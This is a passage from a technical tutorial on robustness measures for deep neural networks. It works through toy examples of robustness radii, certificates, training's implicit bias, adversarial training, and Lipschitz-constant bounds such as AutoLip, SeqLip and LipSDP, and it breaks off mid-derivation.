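# Robustness measures for deep neural networks and the limits of Lipschitz bounds

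## What a robustness measure has to specify

The robustness of a neural network is its ability to keep giving the same answer when its input changes a little. A deep neural network is a program with many adjustable numbers, which training tunes until the program's answers fit a collection of examples. Such networks label photographs, transcribe speech and help radiologists read scans. Many fit their examples well but are still fragile. For example, adding a pattern too faint for a person to notice can change a photograph's label. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on networks with provable stability, traces the discovery to two groups working separately. Biggio and colleagues treated it as a security problem, and Szegedy and colleagues coined the term "adversarial example" for the altered inputs.

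Researchers have not agreed on a number for how robust a given network is. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, wrote that "little has been developed towards a comprehensive measure of robustness" and proposed a score, CLEVER, which estimates how far an input lies from the nearest failure. Researchers still make much the same complaint when they propose new measures. Mu and Lim (2025), in *Get Global Guarantees*, write that the field never agreed which of the existing quantities represents robustness. Pu, Song and Wang (2025), in *NCCR*, find no existing tool that is both fast and universal. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Model Robustness via Fisher Information*, write that existing scores either depend on a particular attack or are hard to interpret. Huang (2026), in *A Measure-Geometric Theory of Robustness in Machine Learning*,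 doubts that a single number could be enough, since each of the usual ones captures "only one projection" of a richer structure.

Some of this disagreement is about vocabulary, and more of it comes from choices that sit unstated behind each number.

### From input to answer

A network takes its input as a vector, or list of numbers. A greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels, such as a handwritten digit from the widely used MNIST collection, is a vector of 784 brightness values. Each layer of the network multiplies the vector by a matrix of trained weights, usually adds a constant, and applies a simple nonlinear function to every entry. A common choice is ReLU (rectified linear unit), which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves other numbers unchanged, so ReLU(3) = 3 and ReLU(−1) = 0. Without a nonlinear function, all the layers could be replaced by a single layer. The last layer outputs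 one score per class, and the network's answer is the class with the highest score.

A network small enough to work out by hand can illustrate most of the definitions. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂. The first layer computes x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ and applies ReLU to both. The second layer leaves the first result unchanged and doubles the second. Its outputs are the scores of classes A and B, and ties go to A. For the input (1, 2), the sum is 3 and the difference is −1. ReLU changes the −1 to 0, so the scores are 3 for A and 0 for B.

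The **margin** is the gap between the score of the predicted class and the next highest score, here 3.

A **perturbation** is any change to an input, whether random, natural or chosen by an adversary. Adding (0.51, −1.51) to the input gives (1.51, 0.49), where the scores are 2.00 and 2.04 and the answer is B. An **adversarial example** is an input altered slightly on purpose to make the answer wrong. The new input is an adversarial example if A is still the right answer and a change of that size counts as slight.

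To call a change to an input "slight", we need a way to measure its size. A **norm** is a rule for the length of a vector. For the perturbation (0.3, −0.4), the ℓ2 norm (ordinary length) is 0.5, the ℓ∞ norm (the largest absolute value of any coordinate) is 0.4, and the ℓ1 norm (the sum of the absolute values) is 0.7. Norms only apply to vectors. A **metric**, or distance, is a more general rule for how far apart two objects are, and it also covers strings, trees and graphs. Hamming distance counts the positions at which two strings of equal length differ, so 10110 and 10011 are at distance 2.

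The **robustness radius** of an input is the largest distance within which the network's answer does not change. At (1, 2) the toy network has an ℓ2 robustness radius of 1.58. At (4, 1), where it answers B by a margin of 1, the radius is only 0.32. The robustness radius is also called the minimum distortion, maximal safe radius or critical ε, among other names. Brau and colleagues use "radius" more loosely, for any safe distance, not only the largest.

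The **Lipschitz constant** is the smallest number L such that the output never changes by more than L times the change in the input. Moving the toy input from (2, 0) to (2.1, −0.1), a distance of 0.14, changes the scores from (2, 4) to (2, 4.4), a distance of 0.4. The ratio is 2.83, and no pair of inputs gives a higher one, so L = 2.83 in the ℓ2 norm. Near (1, 2), the score of B stays at zero and the highest ratio is 1.41, which is a *local* Lipschitz constant, taken only over a region around one input. Both constants describe how the scores change. The answer jumps from A to B at the boundary between the classes, and as Brau and colleagues note, no classifier with more than one answer can be Lipschitz in the strict sense.

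A **certificate** is a computed radius with a proof that it is no larger than the true radius. Dividing the margin at (1, 2) by √2 times the Lipschitz constant gives a certificate of 0.75, which is valid but less than half the true radius of 1.58.

The remaining two terms describe a whole test set. **Robust accuracy** at a given radius is the share of inputs that the network classifies correctly and whose answer does not change within that radius. At radius zero it is ordinary accuracy. **Certified accuracy** is the share that the network classifies correctly and for which it has a certificate of at least that radius. Suppose a network classifies four of five test images correctly, with robustness radii of 0.2, 0.6, 0.9 and 1.4, and its certificates are half as large. At radius 0.5, its robust accuracy is 60% and its certified accuracy is 20%. An attack that failed to change the answer for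 the image with radius 0.2 would give an estimate of 80%.

### The choices behind a number

Every figure in the following table describes the same toy network with the same weights.

| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| ℓ2 robustness radius at (1, 2) | 1.58 |
| ℓ∞ robustness radius at (1, 2) | 1.25 |
| ℓ1 robustness radius at (1, 2) | 1.67 |
| ℓ2 robustness radius at (1, 2) if only x₁ may change | 5.00 |
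| Share of points within ℓ2 distance 2 of (1, 2) that keep the answer A | 94% |
| ℓ2 robustness radius averaged over (1, 2) and (4, 1) | 0.95 |
| Distance to the failure that a search finds by lowering x₂ alone | 1.67 |
| ℓ2 certificate at (1, 2) | 0.75 |

A robustness measure has to specify which changes to the input are allowed. Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues, in *A Formalization of Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, found no consensus on how to define robustness to attack and tried to unify the competing definitions. Their scheme separately specifies the set of admissible inputs, the limit on distance and the behaviour that counts as failure. For images, the admissible set might be all pictures with brightness values between 0 and 1, or only those that differ from the original by a change of lighting or a blocked patch. The choice is more delicate for tables of personal data. Levene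 and Harris (2026), in *Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs*, add noise to numerical features but leave categorical ones such as gender unchanged, because they consider a record with a different gender to be a different record. The toy network has a radius of 1.58 when both inputs can change and 5 when x₂ is fixed. Fixing a feature can never lower the radius, so a large radius may mostly reflect how few changes were allowed.

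A robustness measure has to specify the norm used to measure the size of a perturbation. Shifting every pixel of an MNIST image by 0.1 gives a perturbation with an ℓ∞ norm of 0.1 and an ℓ2 norm of 2.8. Changing one pixel from black to white gives a norm of 1 in both, so it is the larger change in ℓ∞ but the smaller in ℓ2. It is therefore close to meaningless to quote a radius without its norm, or to compare an ℓ∞ radius for one network with an ℓ2 radius for another. The units of the features matter too. Levene and Harris scale the noise on each feature by that feature's spread in the data, because the same noise would otherwise be large for a feature that runs from 0 to 1 and negligible for one that runs into the thousands.

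**Worst case or average.** A robustness radius is a worst-case measure, because a change of answer in a single direction is enough to limit it. The toy network fails the worst-case test within distance 2 of (1, 2), even though about 94% of the points there still get the answer A. In real networks the gap can be much wider. Pu and colleagues trained an image classifier in the ordinary way on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs. It classified 95.01% of unaltered images correctly and 93.49% of images with small random noise, but 0% under projected gradient descent, an attack that follows the network's own gradients towards a wrong answer. A second network with the same structure, trained on adversarial examples, scored 87.24% under noise and 47.19% under attack, so it was worse than the first under noise but better under attack. Average-case accuracy is the appropriate measure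 for random sensor noise, and worst-case accuracy is appropriate when an attacker may search for a change that causes an error.

Probabilistic robustness, which Mu and Lim also list, lies between the two. It tolerates some failures as long as their share among nearby inputs stays below a limit κ. The toy network passes at distance 2 if κ is 10% and fails if κ is 5%. A finite sample cannot determine the exact share, so the evaluator has to add a second parameter, the permitted chance of misjudging whether the share is below κ. Mu and Lim object that each added parameter needs its own justification and makes the result harder to interpret. That seems fair, though the worst-case version also has a free parameter, the radius.

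**One input or a whole data set.** A radius belongs to one input, but someone choosing between two networks needs a figure for each network. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, distinguish the risk at a fixed radius, which is the chance that a random input has a failure within that radius, from the average distance to the nearest failure. Ruan, Wu and colleagues likewise define robustness over a test set as the expected size of the largest safe region. Averages hide the weak inputs. Bosman, Berger and colleagues, in *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*, object that robust accuracy at a preset radius requires knowing the right radius in advance and doesn't show how much an individual input can tolerate. For example, the earlier network with radii 0.2, 0.6, 0.9 and 1.4 and another with radii 0.2, 0.51, 0.52 and 0.53 both have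 a robust accuracy of 60% at radius 0.5, but at 0.55 the first still has 60% and the second has 0%. Bosman and colleagues prefer to report the whole distribution of radii, which avoids this problem but lacks the convenience of a single score.

A robustness measure has to specify whether its result is an estimate or a proven bound. Exact robust accuracy is usually infeasible to compute because, as Mu and Lim point out, even a small MNIST image can have more than 10²⁰⁰ neighbours. A successful attack proves that the network fails, but accuracy under attack can overstate robust accuracy because a failed attack doesn't prove that an input is safe. Certified accuracy can understate it, because an input without a certificate may still be safe. For the toy network, the true value is 1.58, while a lazy search gives 1.67 and the certificate gives 0.75. CLEVER uses sampling to estimate a lower bound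 but doesn't prove it, so its result may fall on either side of the true value. Other methods prove their result, up to a small stated probability of error.

Each proposed measure settles all of these questions, usually implicitly. Levene and Harris, for example, allow Gaussian noise on numerical features, measure its size by standard deviation, take a high percentile of the error rather than the worst case, cover a whole data set and estimate the result from samples. The resulting value is an upper bound on the mean squared error of the predictions that should hold with a chosen probability, such as 95%, so smaller is better. This value cannot be converted into a robustness radius, where larger is better, because the two measure different things.

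### Robust, certifiable and correct

Robustness is a property of the network, while certifiability depends on what someone can prove about it, and Brau and colleagues stress that neither implies the other. Training on heavily altered images may produce a network that is hard to fool in practice, without providing a way to prove that it is. Conversely, a classifier can be easy to certify but fragile. Suppose a classifier compares two numbers and answers A if the first is larger. The distance to its boundary has an exact formula, so certifying it takes almost no computation. At the input (1.00, 0.98), the formula gives an ℓ2 radius of only 0.014, so the classifier is fragile there even though the certificate is exact. Low certified accuracy can therefore result from a weak network or a weak proof, and the number alone isn't enough to tell which.

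A certificate also shows only that an answer is stable, not that it is correct. If the network labels a stop sign as a speed limit sign with a wide margin, the certificate guarantees the same wrong label for every similar image. Robust accuracy and certified accuracy partly address this by counting only inputs that the network classified correctly. This requires known labels, so it can be done on a labeled test set but not for a new input in use.

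Correctness is harder to define when the right answer changes along with the input. Diochnos and colleagues separate three definitions of a successful adversarial example that other papers often conflate. The first compares the network's new answer with its old answer, the second with the true label of the original input, and the third with the true label of the altered input. Suppose the task is to decide whether a string of bits contains an even number of ones, and a classifier gets every string right. Flipping one bit changes both the correct answer and the classifier's answer. Every input therefore has an adversarial example at distance 1 under the first two definitions, but no input has one under the third.

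Diochnos and colleagues prefer the third definition because it is the only one that always guarantees a real mistake. It is also the hardest to use, because, as *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) notes, labels for the perturbed inputs are usually unavailable. That paper adopts the second definition instead. For faint noise on a photograph, the three definitions nearly always agree if the network classified the original correctly, because a small enough change does not alter the true label. That assumption is safe for pixels but much less so for sentences, where inserting one "not" reverses the meaning.

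## Why training guarantees neither the best network nor a robust one

Training sets a network's weights by lowering a **loss**, which measures how badly the network fits its training examples. With two classes, the logistic loss on one example is ln(1 + e^(−m)), where m is the score of the right class minus the score of the other. The toy network answers A at (1, 2) with a margin of 3, so if A is right, its loss there is 0.05. This loss does not depend on the network's scores at nearby inputs, so ordinary training does not optimize for robustness. It also does not reliably reach the lowest possible loss.

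### What gradient descent can promise

Gradient descent computes the slope of the loss with respect to every weight, takes a small step downhill, and repeats this many thousands of times. If the loss is convex and the step size is suitable, this leads to the global minimum. A loss is convex if its value midway between any two sets of weights never exceeds the average of its values at those two sets.

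The loss of a neural network is not convex, as the toy network shows. Swapping its two hidden neurons, along with the weights applied to their outputs, changes the weights but not the function. Averaging the old and new weights gives a network that scores x₁ for A and 2x₁ for B whenever x₁ is positive. This network classifies (1, 2) as B, with a loss of 1.31 there, compared with 0.05 for both original sets of weights.

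For a smooth non-convex loss and a small enough step, gradient descent guarantees only that the loss does not rise and that the slope approaches zero. The slope is also zero at poor local minima, at saddle points and on plateaus. (ReLU has a kink at zero, so for ReLU networks even this much needs extra care.)

Gradient descent can get stuck even in a very small network. In *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks*, Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran (2026) trained a network with one input and two ReLU neurons, whose score is the first neuron's output minus the second's. The training set had two points, −1 with a negative label and 1 with a positive one. Weights that fit both points are easy to write down, yet only 2,368 of 10,000 random starts reached a small loss. The others started with a weight of the wrong sign. For example, if the first neuron is active only at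 −1, it raises the score there, although the label is negative. Gradient descent weakens the neuron until it is inactive at both points. Its gradient is then zero, so training no longer changes it.

### Hard for small networks, easy for very wide ones

A better training algorithm would not remove the difficulty entirely. In 1988 Blum and Rivest proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether any weights make a network of just three neurons, two hidden and one output, fit a given list of examples. Each neuron in their network outputs 1 if a weighted sum of its inputs passes a threshold and 0 otherwise. No known algorithm solves every instance of an NP-complete problem in time that grows only polynomially with the instance's size, and most computer scientists believe that none exists.

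Training ReLU networks is also NP-hard. Goel, Klivans, Manurangsi and Reichman proved in 2021 that minimizing the squared error is NP-hard even for a single ReLU neuron. With two or more neurons, it remains NP-hard even when some network of the same form fits the data perfectly. Froese and Hertrich showed in 2023 that training a two-layer ReLU network is NP-hard even when the inputs have only two coordinates, so high dimension is not the only cause of the difficulty.

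These theorems concern finding an exact minimum on the worst possible data set, for a network whose size is fixed in advance. Training becomes much easier if the size is not fixed. Blum and Rivest, for example, described a network that is hard to train but can be replaced by a more powerful one that is easier to train.

Du, Zhai and colleagues proved in 2019 that gradient descent on a sufficiently wide two-layer ReLU network drives the squared training error towards zero, reducing it by at least a constant factor at every step. Their theorem assumes that the inputs have length 1 and no two are parallel, the labels are bounded, the first-layer weights start at random, the output weights stay fixed and the steps are small. It also requires a width of at least order n⁶ for n training examples, and more if some inputs are nearly parallel. For MNIST's 60,000 training examples, n⁶ is about 5 ×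 10²⁸ neurons. Allen-Zhu, Li and Song proved a similar result in the same year for networks of many layers, with a width polynomial in the number of examples and the depth, provided that no two training inputs are too close together. Later theorems need lower powers of n.

The proofs work because each weight barely has to change when there are that many neurons. Almost every neuron stays active on the same inputs throughout training, so the scores are nearly a linear function of the weights, and the squared error of a linear model is convex. Networks in this regime behave much like kernel regression, an older method that predicts from similarities to the training examples. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) note in *Feature Averaging* that kernel regression usually does worse on new data than real networks do. Practical networks reach near-zero training loss at far smaller widths, so neither the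 hardness theorems nor the early convergence theorems describe them well.

### The same loss with different slopes

Suppose training did find a global minimum. Take the training points −1 and 1 again, with target scores −1 and 1, and let the sign of the score decide the class. Each of the following functions is a small ReLU network.

| Fit | Score | Lipschitz constant | Robustness radius at −1 | Robustness radius at 1 |
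|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | x | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Late step | −1 up to x = 0.8, rising to 1 at x = 0.9, then flat | 20 | 1.85 | 0.15 |
| Middle step | −1 up to x = −0.05, rising to 1 at x = 0.05, then flat | 20 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

All three pass exactly through both targets, so their squared error is zero, the global minimum. Any other loss computed from the two scores is also the same for all three. But the late step changes its answer 0.15 away from a training point, while the straight line changes its answer only at almost seven times that distance. The middle step is as steep as the late step but as robust as the line, because its steep part is far from the data.

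The training loss cannot choose between these fits. In practice the choice falls to the algorithm, the starting weights and the architecture.

### Which fit gradient methods choose

A training algorithm's tendency to find some solutions rather than others that fit the data equally well is called its **implicit bias**, and for some networks researchers can describe it precisely. Lyu and Li, and Ji and Telgarsky, studied ReLU networks in which scaling all the weights only rescales the score. They analyzed training with the logistic or exponential loss under gradient flow, an idealized gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Once the network classifies every training example correctly, the weights grow without bound, but their direction converges. The limiting direction satisfies the first-order conditions for an optimum of the problem of finding the smallest weights that give every training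 example a margin of at least 1.

This sounds like good news for robustness, since for a linear classifier a large margin with small weights is the same thing as a large distance to the boundary. With a hidden layer the two can come apart, as Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, show with an example. It has d training points in d dimensions, where the i-th point has the value √d in coordinate i and zeros elsewhere. Half the points are positive and half are negative. Two networks with d neurons each fit all the labels with a margin of exactly 1:

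- One gives each neuron the weights 2xᵢ/d and a bias (an added constant) of −1, so the neuron is active only near its own point xᵢ.
- The other halves the weights and sets the biases to zero, so every other point lies on the edge of the region where the neuron is active.

The network with zero biases has smaller weights, so it is better by the margin criterion. For d = 784, however, the network with biases of −1 withstands any ℓ2 perturbation smaller than √d/2 = 14. In the network with zero biases, a perturbation of size 2√2 ≈ 2.83 slightly activates all the neurons of the opposite class, and their combined contributions change the score from 1 to −1.

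The general theorem covers two-layer ReLU networks of any width, trained by gradient flow on inputs of length √d that are nearly uncorrelated with one another. Vardi and colleagues prove that a network with a robustness radius proportional to √d exists for such data, but that every network meeting the margin conditions is vulnerable to a perturbation whose size is at most of order √(d/m). Here m is the number of training examples, and each class must make up a fixed share of them. If m is proportional to d and the inputs are almost orthogonal, this bound stays constant as d grows. The same perturbation direction, with its sign reversed for one class, works for every training example.

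The theorem's main weakness is its limit on the data. For exactly orthogonal inputs in 784 dimensions, it covers at most 261 examples. Vardi and colleagues relax this limit by applying the conditions only to the examples with the smallest margin. Their experiments go further, using up to d^1.5 random points in up to 1,000 dimensions. One perturbation much smaller than √d still flipped the network's predictions for all the examples within 10% of the smallest margin, which were at least 92% of the total. Changing the network's width from 100 to 8,000 made almost no difference. But the points were synthetic, with random labels, and both the theorem and the experiments concern robustness only at training points.

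*The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) proves that, on clustered data, gradient flow finds networks that classify new inputs well but are not robust, although robust ones exist. Li and colleagues then proved a version for ordinary gradient descent after a finite number of steps. In their setting, each class consists of several clusters with orthogonal centres, and gradient descent makes every neuron respond to the average of its class's centres instead of to one of them. With k clusters, perturbations of order √(d/k) can fool this network, whereas a network with one neuron per cluster can withstand perturbations of order √d. The proof assumes that d is at least of order k¹⁰, which is very large even for ten clusters, though the averaging also appeared in a simulation with k = 10 and d = 3,072.

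Other results show that this bias isn't inevitable. Li and colleagues changed only the labels, so that the network had to name the cluster and not just the class. They proved that gradient descent then finds a network whose robustness radius is optimal up to a constant factor. In experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10, networks trained with all ten labels also withstood attacks better than networks trained on the same images merged into two classes. Cluster labels alone don't guarantee robustness, since Li and colleagues also construct a network that fits them with near-zero loss and is still fragile. In *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, Min and Vidal (2024) changed the activation function instead. They raised the ReLU output to a power, with a correction for the size of the weights, which favours neurons that point directly at one cluster. For K clusters with centres of length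 1, this raises the critical radius from about 1/√K to about 0.71. With 100 clusters, the radius was about 0.1 before the change. Min and Vidal proved these radii for idealized classifiers and conjectured that training finds those classifiers. Smorodinsky and colleagues report that Min and Vidal later proved a robustness guarantee for gradient flow with this activation.

Even when gradient descent favors a robust network, it may approach one too slowly to matter. In the two-point problem of Smorodinsky and colleagues, the most robust boundary is at 0, and gradient descent converges to it from almost every start that gets the loss low enough, but the remaining distance shrinks only like 1/ln(t) after t steps. More than 10% of these starts would need about e¹⁰⁰ steps, a number with over 40 digits, to come within 0.01 of the best boundary. In those runs the bias parameters started at zero, which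 put the boundary exactly at 0, and training moved it away before bringing it back at this rate.

### How many parameters a smooth fit needs

Another obstacle is the size of the network, not the algorithm. Bubeck and Sellke proved in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* (2021) that if a model with p parameters fits n noisy labels in dimension d too closely, its Lipschitz constant is at least of order √(nd/p). A smooth fit, with a Lipschitz constant of order 1, therefore needs about nd parameters, while fitting the labels without requiring smoothness takes only about n.

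The argument starts with one fixed function whose Lipschitz constant is L. The theorem assumes **isoperimetry**, which means that such a function's values on random inputs typically stay within about L/√d of their mean. To fit noise, the function's deviations from its mean must correlate with the noise across n examples. The probability of this is at most about exp(−nd/L²), ignoring constants. A model with p parameters can represent roughly exp(p) meaningfully different functions, up to a logarithmic factor in the exponent. One of them can be expected to fit the noise only if p is at least about nd/L², so L must be at least about √(nd/p).

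For n = 60,000, d = 784 and p = 1 million parameters, nd is about 47 million and the bound √(nd/p) is about 6.9. Quadrupling the number of parameters halves the bound, which reaches 1 at about 47 million parameters.

The figure of 6.9 omits constants that lower it substantially. *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (2026) restates the original bound with a factor of ε/(2⁹√c) in front, where ε is how far the training error falls below the noise level and c describes how tightly the inputs concentrate. With both set to 1, this factor reduces 6.9 to 0.013, and a logarithmic term lowers it further. The theorem therefore shows how the Lipschitz constant scales but does not usefully bound its value for a network of this size.

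Its assumptions also matter:

- The labels must contain real noise, and the model must fit them more closely than the noise level. In the explicit version, with 60,000 examples and a 1% chance of failure, ε has to be at least 0.86 on a scale where 1 is the maximum. That describes labels close to coin flips, which MNIST's are not.
- The inputs must be independent draws from a distribution with isoperimetry, or from a mixture of such distributions. Points spread evenly over a sphere of radius 1 qualify, but it is unclear how well photographs do. The scale matters too, so 6.9 is not directly a slope per unit of pixel brightness.
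- The parameters must be bounded, and the function must vary smoothly with them.

*A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) drops the condition on the inputs but gets a weaker bound. For arbitrary bounded data, the bound is only of order n^(1/d), according to *Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026). For 60,000 examples in 784 dimensions this is 1.01, which hardly constrains anything.

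More parameters make a smooth fit possible, but experiments by Vardi and colleagues with widths up to 8,000 suggest that training does not necessarily find it. Even a model of unlimited size would retain some sensitivity to its input. In *Lipschitz Bounds and Provably Robust Training by Laplacian Smoothing*, Krishnan, Al Makdah and Pasqualetti minimize the loss over all Lipschitz functions, not just those that a particular network can represent. They find that any required level of performance demands a minimum Lipschitz constant, and that this minimum depends only on the loss and the data distribution. In their example, a classifier for points on a checkerboard becomes more confident as they relax the limit on its slope, until its confidence levels off.

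### Training against an attack

The obvious remedy is to put the perturbations into the loss. **Adversarial training** does this by solving

min over θ of (1/n) Σᵢ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ r of loss(f_θ(xᵢ + δ), yᵢ),

where θ stands for the weights, f_θ for the network and r for the largest perturbation allowed. The inner maximization looks for the worst perturbation δ of each training example, and the outer minimization adjusts the weights to lower the loss there. In practice, training alternates between a few steps of an attack on each example and one step of gradient descent on the weights.

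If training computed the exact worst-case loss, a low value would prove robustness at the training points. But finding the exact maximum is as hard as verifying the network, which is NP-complete for ReLU networks, so training relies on an attack that may miss the worst perturbation. The procedure then minimizes a lower bound on the worst-case loss, as Brau and colleagues point out, so the worst-case loss itself can remain high.

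Take the one-dimensional fits with r = 0.5 and the logistic loss. For the straight line, the worst loss near either training point is 0.47. The late step is flat at both points, so a gradient attack that starts there doesn't move, and the loss it finds is 0.31. The late step would therefore score better in adversarial training with this attack, even though its true worst loss near the point 1 is 1.31. In one dimension, several random starts would soon expose the failure, but no practical number of starts covers the neighbourhood of an image with 784 pixels.

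Adversarial training is still useful. Pu and colleagues used it to train a network that held up far better under attack than the ordinary one, though a stronger attack could narrow the gap. Brau and colleagues describe a long series of other defences that worked against known attacks until somebody built or tuned a better attack.

Robustness at the training points also may not carry over to new inputs. More and colleagues describe *robust overfitting*, in which further adversarial training keeps lowering the worst-case loss on the training set while performance under attack on the test set gets worse. They also prove that noisy labels can force such a gap. If a model with Lipschitz constant L fits the training labels exactly, its worst-case squared error within radius r is at most (Lr)² on the training set. On new data, that error cannot fall below the variance of the label noise, however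 smooth the model is. With Lr = 0.1 and a noise variance of 0.25, the error is at most 0.01 on the training set and at least 0.25 on new data.

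## How a Lipschitz constant proves robustness, and how it is bounded

Proving that an input is safe requires an upper limit on how much any perturbation of a given size can change the scores, and the Lipschitz constant L provides one. Computing L exactly is often infeasible, but any proven upper bound on L also gives a valid certificate, though a looser bound certifies the input only against smaller perturbations.

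### From a margin to a safe radius

Suppose a network predicts class c with margin m and has the Lipschitz constant L in the ℓ2 norm. A perturbation δ changes the scores by a vector e whose length is at most L‖δ‖. It changes the gap between class c and a rival class j by e_c − e_j. The size of this difference is at most √2‖e‖, which it reaches when one score falls by as much as the other rises. The gap therefore shrinks by at most √2 L‖δ‖, and the answer stays the same as long as this is less than m. This gives

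robustness radius ≥ m / (√2 L).

*Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks* (Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues, 2019) proves the same result geometrically. The score vector is m/√2 away from the nearest point where two classes tie, and the perturbation moves it by at most L‖δ‖.

With two classes, a network can use a single score g whose sign decides the answer. The safe radius is then |g(x)| divided by the Lipschitz constant of g, without the √2. The same formula applies to the difference between any two scores of a network with Lipschitz constant L. That difference has a Lipschitz constant of at most √2 L, and often less. At (4, 1), the toy network has a margin of 1 and L = 2.83, so the general formula gives a radius of 0.25. The difference between its two scores has a Lipschitz constant of 3.16, below the bound of √2 L = 4, and using it raises the certified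 radius to 0.32, which is the true radius.

An ℓ2 certificate also covers ℓ∞ perturbations, but with a smaller radius. In d dimensions, the ℓ2 norm of a perturbation can be up to √d times its ℓ∞ norm, so an ℓ2 radius r guarantees only an ℓ∞ radius of r/√d. For an MNIST image, this is r/28.

In 2017 Hein and Andriushchenko replaced the global constant with a local one. Let L_j(R) be the Lipschitz constant of the difference between the scores of c and j over inputs within distance R of x. For any R, a safe radius is the smaller of R and the lowest value of (f_c(x) − f_j(x))/L_j(R) over all rivals j. The radius cannot exceed R because the local constant does not apply beyond that distance. They then choose the R that gives the largest safe radius.

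A local Lipschitz constant can certify a much larger radius than the global one. The "middle step" fit from the earlier comparison of three functions has a score of 1 at x = 1 and a global Lipschitz constant of 20, so the global certificate there is 0.05. The function is flat within 0.95 of that input, so its local constant is zero and the local certificate is 0.95, close to the true radius of 1.00.

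### The steepest slope

The survey *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) starts from the standard fact that the Lipschitz constant of a smooth function with one output is the greatest length of its gradient. *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU networks* (Jordan and Dimakis, 2020) extends this to functions with kinks and several outputs, including ReLU networks.

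A ReLU network is linear wherever the same neurons stay active. With weight matrices W₁ to W_K, its slope there is the matrix

J = W_K D_{K−1} W_{K−1} … D₁ W₁,

where each D is a diagonal matrix with 1 for an active neuron and 0 for an inactive one. The **spectral norm** of a matrix is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. The ℓ2 Lipschitz constant is the largest spectral norm of J over all the patterns of active neurons that some input produces. With n neurons there can be up to 2ⁿ patterns, so checking them one by one soon becomes impossible. The bounding methods differ mainly in how they simplify this search.

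For example, a network with one input and two hidden neurons can compute relu(x) + relu(−x), which equals |x|. Its slope is 1 or −1, so L = 1. A stack of ten copies also has L = 1, because the absolute value of |x| is still |x|. If the sign of |x| − 0.5 decides the class, the score at x = 1.5 is 1.0 and the nearest boundary is at x = 0.5, so the true radius is 1.0. The radius certified with L = 1 is also 1.0.

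### Multiplying the layers

If one function stretches distances by at most a factor of L₁ and the next by at most L₂, their composition stretches them by at most L₁L₂. ReLU never stretches a distance, so the product of the weight matrices' spectral norms is an upper bound on L. Szegedy and colleagues used this bound in their paper on adversarial examples.

For |x|, the two weight matrices are a column with entries 1 and −1 and a row with entries 1 and 1. Both have a spectral norm of √2, so the bound is 2, twice the true constant. This factor of 2 compounds, so the bound for ten copies is 2¹⁰ = 1,024, three orders of magnitude too large. The certificate at x = 1.5 falls to about 0.001. For the toy network, however, the product is √2 × 2 ≈ 2.83, which equals the true constant.

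**Power iteration** computes the spectral norm of a matrix W. It starts with a random vector v, multiplies it by W and then by the transpose Wᵀ, rescales the result to length 1, and repeats. The vector turns towards the direction that W stretches most, and the length of Wv approaches the spectral norm. For a convolutional layer, which applies the same small filter across an image, the full matrix can be too large to write down. Scaman and Virmaux (2018), in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, avoid this problem by computing WᵀWv as the gradient of ½‖Wv‖², which standard deep-learning software does automatically. Every estimate from power iteration is at most the true norm, so a strict proof has to add an allowance for stopping early.

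Scaman and Virmaux extend the product bound to any function that automatic differentiation software can differentiate. Their algorithm, AutoLip, goes through the operations in order. For each operation, it multiplies the largest possible slope with respect to each input by the bound already found for that input, and adds the results. For an ordinary chain of layers, this gives the product bound. AutoLip also handles networks with branches, but it misses cancellation between them, so it gives a bound of 2 for x − x, which is always zero.

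The bound also depends on the Lipschitz constants of the activation functions. Scaman and Virmaux give a constant of 1 for the sigmoid, an S-shaped alternative to ReLU, but Luo and colleagues prove that it is 1/4. Using 1 instead of 1/4 for ten sigmoid layers makes the bound about a million times larger.

### Allowing for inactive neurons

The product bound is exact only if each layer's output can line up with the direction that the next matrix stretches most. In the network for |x|, the first matrix sends every input along (1, −1), but the second matrix stretches the perpendicular direction (1, 1) most. Switching off one neuron turns the signal partly towards (1, 1), but only half of the signal gets through, so the bound of 2 is twice the true Lipschitz constant.

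SeqLip, the second algorithm from Scaman and Virmaux, accounts for this misalignment. It splits every weight matrix into rotations and stretches (the singular value decomposition) and divides the stretching between the activation layers on either side. For each activation layer, it finds the on/off pattern that gives the largest stretch, then multiplies these maximum stretches together. On the ten-fold stack, every factor is 1, so SeqLip gives the exact constant. In an idealized case with random directions and one dominant stretch per matrix, each activation layer reduces the bound by a factor of π, so four layers would lower it almost a hundredfold.

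SeqLip can try every pattern for layers of up to about 20 neurons, a size at which there are about a million patterns. Larger layers require a greedy search, which may miss the worst pattern. In the largest experiments, Scaman and Virmaux also kept only the 200 largest singular values of each matrix. These shortcuts make the result an estimate, not a proven bound, although the greedy search came within 1% of the exact optimum wherever they could check it.

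For networks with two inputs and 20 neurons per layer, a grid search gives a good approximation of L, so the bounds can be compared with it. For a four-layer network, the grid search gave 6.6, SeqLip gave 21.5 and the product bound was 33. For a ten-layer network, the grid search gave 17, SeqLip gave 2,463 and the product bound was 19,248. At ten layers, SeqLip's estimate was about an eighth of the product bound but still over 100 times the grid-search value.

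### Semidefinite programming

LipSDP, the method of Fazlyab and colleagues, replaces each neuron with an inequality. If the input to a ReLU neuron changes by z, its output changes by some a between 0 and z, so a(z − a) ≥ 0. For |x|, let the input change by u and the outputs of the two neurons change by a and b. The inequalities are then a(u − a) ≥ 0 and b(−u − b) ≥ 0, and the output of the network changes by a + b. Multiplying out confirms that

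u² − (a + b)² = (u − a + b)² + 2a(u − a) + 2b(−u − b).

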